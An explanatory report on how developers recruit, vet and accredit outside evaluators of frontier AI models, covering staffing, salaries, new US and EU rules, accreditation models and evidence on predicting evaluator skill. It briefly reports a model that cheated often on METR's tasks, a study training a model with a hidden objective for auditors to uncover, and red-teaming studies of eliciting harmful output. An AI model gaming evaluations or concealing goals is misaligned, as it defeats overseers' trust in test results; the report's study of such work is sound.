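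Developers increasingly rely on organisations for outside evaluations. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking help from a few small groups, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors. An organisation can replace a researcher who falls ill and keep its test software between projects, but developers are now competing for the same few teams.

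### The supply of evaluators

METR has more money than it can easily turn into staff. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Its workforce has grown more slowly. *Head of People*, a METR job advertisement from around October 2024, put the team at about 20 people. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an April 2026 New York Times report carried by the Indian Express, described METR as a nonprofit of 30 people. METR's website now lists at least 25 technical staff, excluding leadership.

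METR's research advertisement offered $250,000 to $450,000 a year. At the midpoint of $350,000, the $71 million in commitments would pay 25 researchers for about eight years. METR has many other costs, and the commitments may be spread over several years, but salaries alone do not seem to hold back its growth. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said that the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

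Other evaluators may have the opposite problem, a shortage of funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", because the field lacks a viable business model. Both accounts can be right, since donors may prefer the best-known group. But METR is not the only group to attract funding. FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), though this pays for research and general field-building as well as any evaluations.

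METR's figures don't represent the whole field, because Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI recruit under different conditions. Up-to-date staff numbers for those three are hard to find, and the growth of commercial evaluators such as Vals AI and EquiStamp is also hard to measure, since private firms have less need than charities to explain their finances. Anthropic's deal with Faculty shows that a large consultancy can enter the market quickly by reassigning existing staff.

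### Competing with developers for staff

Evaluators have to hire from the same pool as the companies they evaluate. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and its forensics post paid between $402,048 and $578,583 a year. OpenAI offered its biosafety specialist between $158,400 and $320,000, plus equity. The jobs are too different to tell from these figures who pays more, but METR evidently pays more than a typical charity. A nonprofit cannot match the equity, which may be worth more than the salary if the company's value rises.

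Evaluation has also become much more expensive. The lowest salary for METR's forensics post is about twice the highest estimate for the entire GPT‑4 red team's time. A full-time investigator does far more than a professor who contributes 20 hours, but a small group that pays such salaries cannot keep many specialists on staff for fields it only needs occasionally. It may do better to employ engineers and test designers permanently and bring in virologists for individual projects.

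Developers can make the shortage worse by hiring experienced evaluators. Someone with the eight years of experience OpenAI wanted could just as well have tested models for an outside group. The loss is smaller if the new employee recruits and supports outside experts, as in this post.

### Who is left out

OpenAI acknowledged early on that its choice of testers affected what they looked for. It had selected the GPT‑4 red team for prior research or experience, which favoured people with higher degrees or industry careers and ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought this selection had probably influenced how the team interpreted risks and tested the model's politics and values, and had probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already worry about.

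The few exceptions on the team found problems that others might have missed. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, tested GPT‑4 in English and Farsi and found more invented names, numbers and events in the Farsi answers. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, reported biased and prejudicial answers about particular groups. The Red Teaming Network's preference for multilingual applicants from many regions was a sensible response, though OpenAI did not say in the call or its later paper how much the membership changed.

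Evaluators can also be included in an evaluation without having much say over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between authority over an evaluation's design and authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. The paper examines twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Africans controlled both design and infrastructure in only two: Sunbird AI's work on speech recognition in Uganda and SAfriSenti, a South African sentiment analysis project. These were also the only two it rated as highly independent. It rated projects in which Africans led the design but relied on others' infrastructure as partially independent at most.

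Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve publicly documented projects are also too few for statistics, but they do illustrate the practical difficulty. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, needed five short-term sources of computing support, each with its own application. None of the benchmarking projects documented access to a model before its release, so their findings came too late to affect the release decision.

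Kenya's role in international testing is an example of partial inclusion. Adan and colleagues studied three joint exercises by a ten-member network of government AI institutes. In the second exercise, Kenyan staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, in July 2025, they also built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Only one other institute outside the leading group contributed new tasks. But the lead institute ran Kenya's tasks, and the scoring used the lead institute's instruments. Automated scoring in that exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, was not a member of the network.

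National income does not fully explain this, because as far as the reports show, Canada did not run models in any of the exercises either. It is also unclear from the reports whether Kenya or Canada wanted to. The lesson for recruiters is to decide what an expert will control as well as where the expert comes from. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in joint testing get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

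The range of disciplines may also be narrowing. OpenAI's 2023 list included sociology, education and child safety. METR's 2026 advertisements focus on misalignment and fully automated AI research, which suits its mission, but its new money will do little for those other fields. Anyone who wants child-safety specialists to test a model will still have to find and pay them separately.

### Common recruitment mistakes

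Recruiters short of time tend to return to evaluators who have done well before. Between 22 September and 5 November 2026, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of sections of an Anthropic risk report and the monitoring exercise at OpenAI, while also conducting its second industry-wide risk assessment. METR's experience makes it an obvious choice, but its staff have limited time, and a blind spot in its methods could affect the evidence on several companies at once.

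Repeatedly inviting the same testers may also give them a head start in their research or business, because they see models before others do. Ahmad and colleagues call this "picking early winners". A developer can reduce both problems by reserving some places in each project for newcomers and pairing them with experienced evaluators. This takes time during the test, so it is easier in scheduled assessments than in the last week before a launch.

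Another mistake is to recruit experts before deciding which question they should answer. A developer that asks for "biologists" may end up with an ecologist and a geneticist when it needs people who have grown viruses. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company's internal teams set the first priorities, and outside testers refine or expand them later. Testers need that freedom to expand. Those who tested GPT‑4o's voice feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked, which a narrow list of questions could easily have missed. One solution is to consult two or three experts while drafting the question, recruit the rest once it is clear, and leave part of the testing time open.

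Finally, recruiters may bring in excellent domain experts who do not know how to test a model. The experts who tested GPT‑4 struggled to bring out the behaviour OpenAI was interested in when they used the base model, an early form without the later training to follow instructions. OpenAI therefore left the base model out of its comparison and reported on two later versions instead. Better interfaces and instructions help, and Ahmad and colleagues describe software that shows several answers side by side so that a non-programmer can compare them. They also expect that judging answers will require more knowledge as models improve. A virologist who can still spot a subtle error in a protocol will then be even harder to find, and it makes little sense to spend that person's few available hours on learning to write prompts.

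## Checking qualifications and accrediting evaluators

A recruiter who has found a suitable virologist or testing firm still has to confirm what they claim about themselves. Most facts in a competency record are quick to check. Testing whether someone can do the work takes longer, because an expert has to set and mark a sample task.

The times below are rough estimates for one candidate who has agreed to the checks and supplied contact details. They exclude security background checks.

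| Check | How to do it | Usual time | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Compare an official document with the person, face to face or by video | Under an hour | Any question of skill |
| Degrees | Ask the university or a national verification service | A day to two weeks | Whether the person has practised since |
| Employment | Contact former employers | A few days to two weeks | Quality of work, since many employers confirm only dates and job titles |
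| Publications | Find the papers and ask the candidate about one of them | Two or three hours | Who did what on a paper with many authors |
| References | Call former colleagues, including one the candidate did not suggest | Two days to a week | Whether the referee is being polite |
| Past evaluation reports | Read one closely and question the candidate about its methods | Half a day to two days | Work that a client keeps confidential |
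| Work sample | Set a small piece of the real task and have an expert mark it | One to three days | Performance over several weeks or on a different task |

Most of the time these checks take is spent waiting, and the recruiter can run them at the same time, so a full set takes about two weeks. A recruiter with only three days could confirm the candidate's identity, call one former colleague and set a work sample. The university's reply about the candidate's qualifications might arrive after testing has begun.

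Even the most experienced candidates may be unable to share past reports, because the work can be confidential. OpenAI, for example, warned members of its Red Teaming Network that their work might stay confidential indefinitely. In such cases, the recruiter can ask the former client to confirm the subject, dates and quality of the work without revealing the findings.

### People, teams and organisations

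A recruiter can check a team by going through the test plan and asking who will do each task and what evidence shows that they can. For the biology evaluation, the recruiter would need evidence that two people have grown viruses, that another has designed experiments and that the engineer has built software. California's AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) has a similar rule that the people assigned to an AI audit must "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" it needs.

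Competent people can also produce unreliable results if their organisation works carelessly. Someone has to record which checkpoint each result came from, have a second person check the scoring, log failed runs and keep the test questions from leaking. A recruiter can pick one number from a past report and ask the organisation to trace it back to the model's raw outputs. This should take a well-run organisation less than a day.

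An organisation's good reputation does not guarantee the skill of the people it sends. Some of the staff a large consultancy assigns may never have tested a frontier model. The developer can ask for the contract to name the individuals who will do the work, and check each of them.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to regulate who may evaluate AI, but neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying evaluators exist yet, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The entries below on Illinois and the federal bill are based on that paper's overview of American legislation.

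| Rule | Status | Who decides that an evaluator qualifies | Evidence | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary, published July 2025 | The developer, which answers to the EU's AI Office | Expertise in the risk, skill in model evaluation, information security, a promise of confidentiality | How much expertise is enough |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | The state's Government Operations Agency | An application with qualifications, methods and supporting documents | The detailed criteria, due by 1 January 2028 |
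| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026, with compulsory registration from 2029 | Nobody in advance | The auditor's own filing | Which industry standards are appropriate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026, with annual audits from 2028 | No designated authority | Competence and financial independence | What makes an auditor competent |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026, not passed | The Department of Commerce, through licences | For the department to settle | Most details of the licence |

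**The EU Code.** The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the central requirement, that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code does not specify a minimum number of years of experience, an examination or a list of approved organisations. One developer could therefore accept a university laboratory that another would reject as too inexperienced.

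A developer may go without an outside evaluator if it searched early and could not appoint a qualified one. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Since 20 business days is also the Code's usual length for testing, a developer that completes the call before testing begins has to start at least eight weeks before release. The exception is open to abuse because the developer judges the candidates itself and saves time and money if none of them qualifies.

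The European think tank interface said outside assessment was probably the most contentious measure during the drafting. The think tank supported the measure against industry opposition and compared it with the outside checks that Europe already requires for syringes and boilers.

California's SB 813 creates a voluntary official status called independent verification organisation (IVO). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency reviewing the application verify its claims. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess AI risks and choose suitable measures, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over false statements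 in its application or lapses in cybersecurity.

The law sets a 2028 deadline for the agency's rules, and the first designations may come later. Kalkar and colleagues instead give 2028 as the deadline for organisations to obtain the designation. No developer has to hire an IVO.

The law's wording also makes it unclear how well the status will suit evaluators of unreleased models. The agency has to judge applicants with respect to a system or model "in operation", a phrase that fits a product in use better than a checkpoint. The law defines an IVO as an AI auditor, which examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, but another provision allows an organisation to register without conducting such audits. An earlier version of the law, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would also have counted assessments against an "advanced safety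 standard" as audits. The agency will have to decide whether a group that only tests what models can do is eligible.

From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting an audit of compliance with state law on AI without registering. Auditors must list their certifications, describe their services in at most 500 words and file a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards they apply and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a notice that it does not endorse the auditor.

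A buyer can use the registry to compare auditors' claims, but registration does not prove competence. The main protection comes after registration, when anyone can report misconduct and the agency can remove an auditor once it has given them notice and a chance to respond. A voluntary test of a model's hacking ability before release would probably not count as a compliance audit, so the tester would not need to register.

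Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual outside audit concerned with catastrophic risks. No authority designates the auditors, so a developer will presumably choose one and defend the choice later if anyone challenges it. Designation in California might help an auditor show that it is competent, but California may not publish its criteria until the first Illinois audits are beginning.

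The FRONTIER AI Act would go further and require assessments every six months from licensed IVOs. CAISI, the federal centre that already tests models, would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. The bill has sponsors from both parties, but Kalkar and colleagues' October overview still lists it as introduced, and on 10 September MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled. MLex expects other states to follow California in 2027.

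A separate discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI itself license evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a body that designates evaluators should not also conduct evaluations, because doing both creates a conflict of interest. The draft would also protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits, except over wilful misconduct, and would override some state laws on AI.

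### How laboratories and security testers qualify

Other industries have much longer experience of deciding whom to trust with technical tests. Testing laboratories can be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for laboratory competence. The accreditation covers particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water is not automatically accredited to measure it in toys.

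To become accredited, a laboratory writes down its methods and procedures, chooses the tests it wants covered, and applies to an accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. Assessors read the documents, visit the laboratory and watch staff carry out tests. They also examine equipment, records and the laboratory's results in proficiency tests. The laboratory corrects any faults they find, and the accreditation body decides whether to accredit it. A first accreditation typically takes from several months to more than a year, including preparation. The assessors then return at regular intervals.

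Finance has a different arrangement for testers who attack a bank's live systems to find weaknesses. The European Central Bank and national central banks set out a common method for these tests, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that authorities select to run such tests at least every three years.

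DORA has no general licence for these testers. The bank chooses them and has to establish that they meet the legal requirements:

- They need a strong reputation and specific expertise in security testing.
- They must either hold certification from an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct.
- They also need professional insurance and an independent report on how they manage the risks of testing.

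Detailed EU rules also require the firm to supply at least five references from earlier assignments. The team it sends must include a manager with at least five years of relevant experience and at least two other testers with two years each. In exceptional cases, a bank can use testers who don't meet some of these requirements if it reduces the resulting risks and records how.

A tester whose references and insurance are in order can supply the evidence within days, but preparing the whole test takes months and the attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. The supervising authority follows the test and afterwards attests that the bank conducted it according to the rules. This attestation covers only that test and does not permanently qualify the testers.

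The financial scheme is closer to what a developer needs before a launch, because its requirements concern the people on the job and their earlier work, which a developer could check without waiting for a new institution. But security testing was already an established trade when regulators wrote these rules. A frontier developer that demanded five references for testing models for covert sabotage might exclude nearly everyone.

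The laboratory scheme suits tests that stay the same for years. For AI, an accreditation body could already assess whether an organisation keeps good records, protects test material and reports uncertainty. Elicitation would be harder to assess, because evaluators may have to invent a new approach during the test. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, covers organisations that audit and certify how companies manage their AI systems, but a certifier can meet it without being able to draw out a model's full capabilities.

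### The dispute over accreditation

Supporters argue that accreditation spares every buyer from repeating the same checks. A developer with two weeks left could choose from a list of organisations whose staff and procedures have already been examined. Insurers and courts, which usually lack the expertise to judge an evaluator, could use the same list. Accreditation also makes it harder for unqualified firms to enter a market where demand is rising fast. A poor evaluator may be cheaper and quicker than a good one, and a buyer who cannot tell them apart has little reason to pay more for the good one.

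Some of the support comes from organisations with a stake in the outcome. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, as the sponsor of SB 813. Werner (2025), in *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*, reported that BABL AI, an AI audit firm, backed an earlier version of AB 1405. An established auditor may want to keep out careless competitors, but it also benefits if honest newcomers find it harder to enter the market.

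Evaluation methods can change too fast for accreditation to keep up. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a new model about every two months on average. If an accreditation body takes a year to approve a method, the method may no longer work by then. METR's standard time-horizon method produced an estimate for GPT‑5.6 Sol that METR did not trust because the model had cheated so often. A laboratory accredited for that method could have followed every step correctly and still misled its readers if it had reported only the result.

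There is little scientific basis for a fixed list of methods. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly, and that some new safety practices conflict with established ways of managing risk.

Accreditation can still allow methods to change. Laboratory accreditors can grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory modify its methods within agreed limits without reapplying each time. Under SB 813, an IVO names its methods when it applies and reports changes annually, and the agency has to review its own criteria regularly. The agency has yet to write the rules that will determine whether an IVO needs permission before it changes a method. If permission is required, the process will be too slow for pre-deployment evaluation.

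Kalkar and colleagues propose that accreditation start with technical skill, knowledge of the subject and documented quality management, which an official can verify now. Approved methods would become compulsory only after independent researchers had shown that they work. Evaluators would also have to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. This order seems right, although early accreditation would give buyers less assurance than they might expect.

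AB 1405 gives some support to the fear that large consultancies and accounting firms will dominate. Licensed accountants and their firms must register, but they automatically satisfy the law's requirements for independence and team competence if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards cover competence, but they were written for accountants. A nonprofit of machine-learning researchers has to meet AB 1405's requirements directly.

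Fees could also be harder for small groups to pay. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered the full cost, each auditor would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year if 50 registered, or $10,000 to $20,000 if 500 did. The law only caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, so taxpayers could cover part of it.

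Brundage and colleagues suggest certification in tiers, with endorsements for specialities. A small biosecurity group could qualify for biology without proving it can audit a company's finances or network security. They would also let several organisations form a consortium. Kalkar and colleagues would adapt the requirements to an organisation's size, so a small group might need detailed protocols and declarations of interest but no compliance department. They want one organisation in any consortium to remain accountable for the result. These ideas would lower the barriers considerably, but someone would still have to organise the consortium and keep its paperwork current.

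An official designation can create false confidence by lending authority to bad work. The major credit rating agencies had official US designation before the 2008 financial crisis and still gave top ratings to risky securities, though Kalkar and colleagues mainly attribute this to banks choosing and paying the agencies. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that audits could decline into ticking boxes.

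Both groups therefore want someone to keep checking the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They base this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. Kalkar and colleagues would have an oversight body review a random sample of evaluations, plus any that have serious consequences or attract credible complaints. An evaluator with serious or repeated faults would get no new assignments until the body had reviewed its status.

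Kalkar and colleagues also recommend proficiency tests for individual evaluators, hidden among their normal assignments if possible, so that evaluators cannot prepare. An organiser could, for instance, train a secret fault into a model and see who finds it. Kalkar and colleagues also propose a professional certificate that evaluators would renew periodically, as privacy specialists already do. The certificate would be useful only if the tests kept up with new models.

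### What approval should be worth

How strict accreditation needs to be depends on what a developer gains from it. SB 813 began as a much stronger proposal, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). California's attorney general would have designated private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise.

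This would have given developers a strong reason to hire evaluators, but it would also have rewarded them for finding the most lenient one, and an evaluator's error could have made it harder for victims to win compensation. Under the final law, a court may instead take an audit into account but does not have to accept its conclusion. Connecticut's pilot scheme, enacted in May 2026 for up to five IVOs, likewise lets verified companies use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

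Kalkar and colleagues take a similar view, that an evaluation should provide evidence and leave the decision to regulators, courts or buyers. They would also limit each finding to the system and use that the evaluator examined. More broadly, they complain that most American proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect everyday harm in schools, workplaces and public services. They work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, some of which could benefit from a wider market. But their complaint also matters for checking qualifications, since an expert on bioweapons may know little about how a tutoring program treats children.

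No accreditation scheme for evaluators is finished as of late 2026, but a developer can still do some of the checking once and reuse it. It could keep a dated file for each person and organisation, with confirmed degrees, named references, a marked work sample and one past result traced to its source. When a new model checkpoint arrives, the developer would only have to update the file and set a short task that matches the new question. If the evaluators consent, several developers could share the basic checks so that small organisations don't have to prove the same facts repeatedly. Each developer should still set its own task, because otherwise one mistake about someone's skill would spread to every company that used the file.

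## Does a past record predict performance on a new kind of evaluation?

A developer that keeps a file on each evaluator assumes that people who did well on earlier tasks will do well on the next one. That assumption is fairly safe if the next task resembles the earlier ones. Frontier model tasks often don't, because developers especially want outside help evaluating abilities that earlier models lacked.

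Suppose that 50 evaluators with known competency records all carry out a kind of evaluation that none of them has seen before. The developer ranks them by their records and then by how well they did. The question is how closely the two rankings agree. Psychologists who study hiring express the answer as a correlation, r, which they call the validity of the predictor, here the record. If r = 1, the record ranks the evaluators perfectly. If r = 0, choosing evaluators by their records is no better than choosing at random.

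A past record may help a developer exclude unqualified people even if it doesn't help rank the qualified ones. A doctorate in virology distinguishes a virologist from a lawyer, but it doesn't help a developer choose among ten virologists who all have one.

No published study seems to have made this comparison with AI evaluators. One reason may be the number of people it would take. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true validity of 0.33 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 70 evaluators, and for a true validity of 0.07 they would need about 1,600. The field has only a few dozen organisations, though several of them together could probably supply 70 people.

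Researchers would also have to know the right answers to judge who did well. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data, so the result is better evidence about the effect of access than about the teams' ability. Four teams would also be too few to test whether past records predict performance.

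### Evidence from AI testing

Specialists can do poorly on unfamiliar questions even within their own speciality. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and other researchers released in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Experts averaged only about 22% on it, even though they could search the internet and got questions matched to their own areas. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites SecureBio's finding that, on a similar test of laboratory work with human pathogens, a score of 31% exceeds the median of expert biologists, who also answered only questions in their own areas.

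The questions are deliberately hard and a partly right answer earns nothing, so these scores do not mean that virologists are incompetent. But a virologist's expertise is evidently narrower than a recruiter might assume from a CV. Calculating validity would also require knowing whether the virologists with the strongest records scored highest, which an average does not show.

Beam, the AI model in the report, scored 61% on the human pathogen test, so virologists may have to judge a model's answers to questions they could not have answered themselves. Spotting a mistake is often easier than producing the right answer, but a recruiter should check that the expert can spot mistakes in such answers.

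*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the software tasks it uses to measure AI models. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On the longer tasks, which take from a minute to many hours, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%), though an appendix gives a total of about 460 attempts, which would make the success rate 62%. METR thought many of the failures had little to do with skill, because its payment scheme encouraged people to abandon hard tasks for ones where they expected to earn more. The paper does not compare the CVs of those who succeeded and those who failed, so it shows only that a good CV did not guarantee success.

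METR also asked outside contractors to fix problems in its own code that its staff had already solved, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a staff member 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes. Contractors often didn't know the tools that METR's code relied on. Members of both groups then marked solutions. Staff members' marks correlated with each other at 88–91%, and contractors' marks at only 50–60%. The experiment covered only a handful of problems, but it suggests that an experienced newcomer needs time to learn the developer's systems before testing or marking anything.

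In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 participants in a university hacking competition, who had 24 hours to solve 17 newly written security puzzles with the help of an AI assistant. Eight of the ten highest scorers had attended two or fewer earlier competitions. This is only weak evidence that experience doesn't matter, because just 5 of the 41 had attended five or more competitions, and a random group of ten would have included only about one of them.

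Knowledge of the subject predicted performance better. All but one of these inexperienced high scorers rated their own security knowledge as at least intermediate, compared with 19 of the 41 participants overall. Practice with AI tools also seemed to help. Tang and colleagues measured it by the number of security problems participants had already solved with AI. Of those with little security knowledge but much AI practice, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Of those with neither, 85% solved one puzzle or none. Most participants were undergraduates, and they assessed themselves. Still, a recruiter would do better to ask candidates which similar problems they have solved than how many events they have attended.

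In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 American crowdworkers tried to get Anthropic's early models to say harmful things. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts. By their own ratings, some workers were far more successful than others. Anthropic had collected the data anonymously, so it could not test whether people's backgrounds explained the difference. It also did not try the most successful workers on a different kind of task.

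A red teamer's success may depend partly on the instructions they were given. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested this with an AI model as the attacker. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and ran 22,500 attacks on five other models, keeping the attacker and its method the same. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. Very broad and very specific instructions both worked better than moderately specific ones. People may react differently, but two red teamers who report 5 and 15 findings from separate exercises may still be equally skilled, so a recruiter comparing them should also ask for the instructions.

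Bug bounties produce long records of who found what, and Google, which runs separate programmes for different products, could use its records to check whether people who find flaws in one also find them in another. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) counts 957 flaws from 487 researchers where Google had raised its rewards, and 367 flaws from 199 researchers in two programmes where it had not. Very few researchers appeared in both groups, so these data are little help in judging how skill carries over. Researchers in the first group found about two flaws each over two years, which is too few to rank most of them reliably even on familiar work.

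### Why good evaluators find different problems

Specialists who test whether software is easy to use have found that competent people who examine the same system with the same method report different problems. They call this the evaluator effect and have studied it since the 1990s. *The Evaluator Effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2001) reviewed 11 studies. For each pair of evaluators, it divided the number of problems both had found by the number at least one had found. Average agreement ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies.

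In one of these studies, four evaluators watched the same video recordings of people using a program. They found 93 problems between them, but only 20% were noticed by all four, and 46% were noticed by just one. Whole teams disagree as well. When nine professional teams tested the email service Hotmail, they reported 310 different problems, 232 of which appeared in only one team's report.

Usability is partly a matter of opinion, and some of the problems that only one evaluator reported may have been false alarms. AI testing can be more objective when a task has a definite right answer, but even automatic scoring methods give different verdicts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared methods on 2,160 attempts by AI agents at customer-service tasks. The benchmark's own scoring and an AI judge, which people often use interchangeably, gave the same verdict on 56.2% of the attempts.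 When the judge scored an attempt twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but this consistency doesn't show that its verdicts were right.

The evaluator effect limits how well any record can predict someone's performance on a single evaluation. If two equally good evaluators notice different things, who does better depends partly on which flaws the model has. A developer can find more of the flaws by hiring both.

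### Reputation, calibration and forecasting records

Experts seem to be poor judges of which of their colleagues will be accurate. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman and colleagues asked groups of experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer questions in their field. The experts largely agreed on who would do best, and tended to favour people with more experience and higher standing, but their rankings were a poor guide to the results. A recruiter who relies on referrals should therefore not take agreement among referees as confirmation that a candidate will be accurate.

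*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes an older finding by the psychologist James Shanteau that helps explain this. Experts are most reliable when they can break a problem into parts, check their answers against a definite standard and get regular feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but an AI evaluator who declares a model safe may never learn about a flaw that nobody found, and can gain years of experience with little correction.

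**Cooke's method.** Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, developed a way to weight experts by tested accuracy instead of reputation. Each expert estimates quantities in their field whose true values the organiser knows or will soon know. For each quantity, the expert gives three numbers that the true value should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, respectively. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

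After N questions, the organiser calculates the share s of true answers that fell into each range, and measures how far these shares are from p:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score C is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2N × I(s, p). The organiser also calculates an information score K, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. The expert's weight is w = C × K, or zero if C is below a chosen cut-off. On the questions that matter, the group's answer is the average of the experts' probability distributions, weighted by w.

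Suppose that two evaluators each answer 20 such questions.

- Amina's true answers fall into the four ranges 2, 8, 8 and 2 times. I is about 0.044, 2N × I is about 1.8, and her calibration score is 0.62.
- Ben's fall 5, 5, 5 and 5 times, so half of them are outside the ranges that should have contained 90%. I is about 0.51, 2N × I is about 20.4, and his calibration score is 0.0001.

Ben would get almost no weight even if his narrower ranges doubled his information score. He may know as much as Amina, but he is so overconfident that a developer would have trouble using his estimates.

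A method that weights experts to fit known answers will look good on those answers, so a fair test uses questions the organiser held back. Colson and Cooke ran this test on 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), and the weighted average did better than a plain average in 26 of them. Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage in an earlier, smaller set of studies, though Cooke objected to the way he held questions back. Overall the evidence favours testing experts, but these studies took their test questions from the same field as the questions of interest, so they offer less support for using scores in virology to choose someone for an evaluation of AI agents.

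An organiser could write suitable questions for AI evaluators from its unpublished results. It might ask in what percentage of runs an older model completed a given task, or how many points the model's score rose when testers gave it a code editor. These questions are easy to mark and can give candidates feedback that their normal work rarely provides.

The best evidence that skill persists on new questions comes from forecasting tournaments. In the 2010s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave the name "superforecasters" to the top 2% of forecasters in each year of a large tournament. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that individuals' results correlated at about 0.65 from one year to the next, and that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year. The questions were new but of the same general kind, mostly about world politics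 and economics.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes ten people whom the forecasting website Metaculus hired for their good past results. The Brier score measures the squared distance between a forecast and what happened, so someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 and a perfect forecaster scores 0. On new questions the group had a median score of 0.0225 but a mean of 0.1573, because its forecasts were usually close to the truth but occasionally very wrong. An occasional bad miss matters more than the typical result for an evaluator, who may face only one or two crucial questions a year.

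*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared forecasting records with credentials on a question that was new to everyone involved. The nonprofit Active Site was testing whether AI models helped 153 novices with laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

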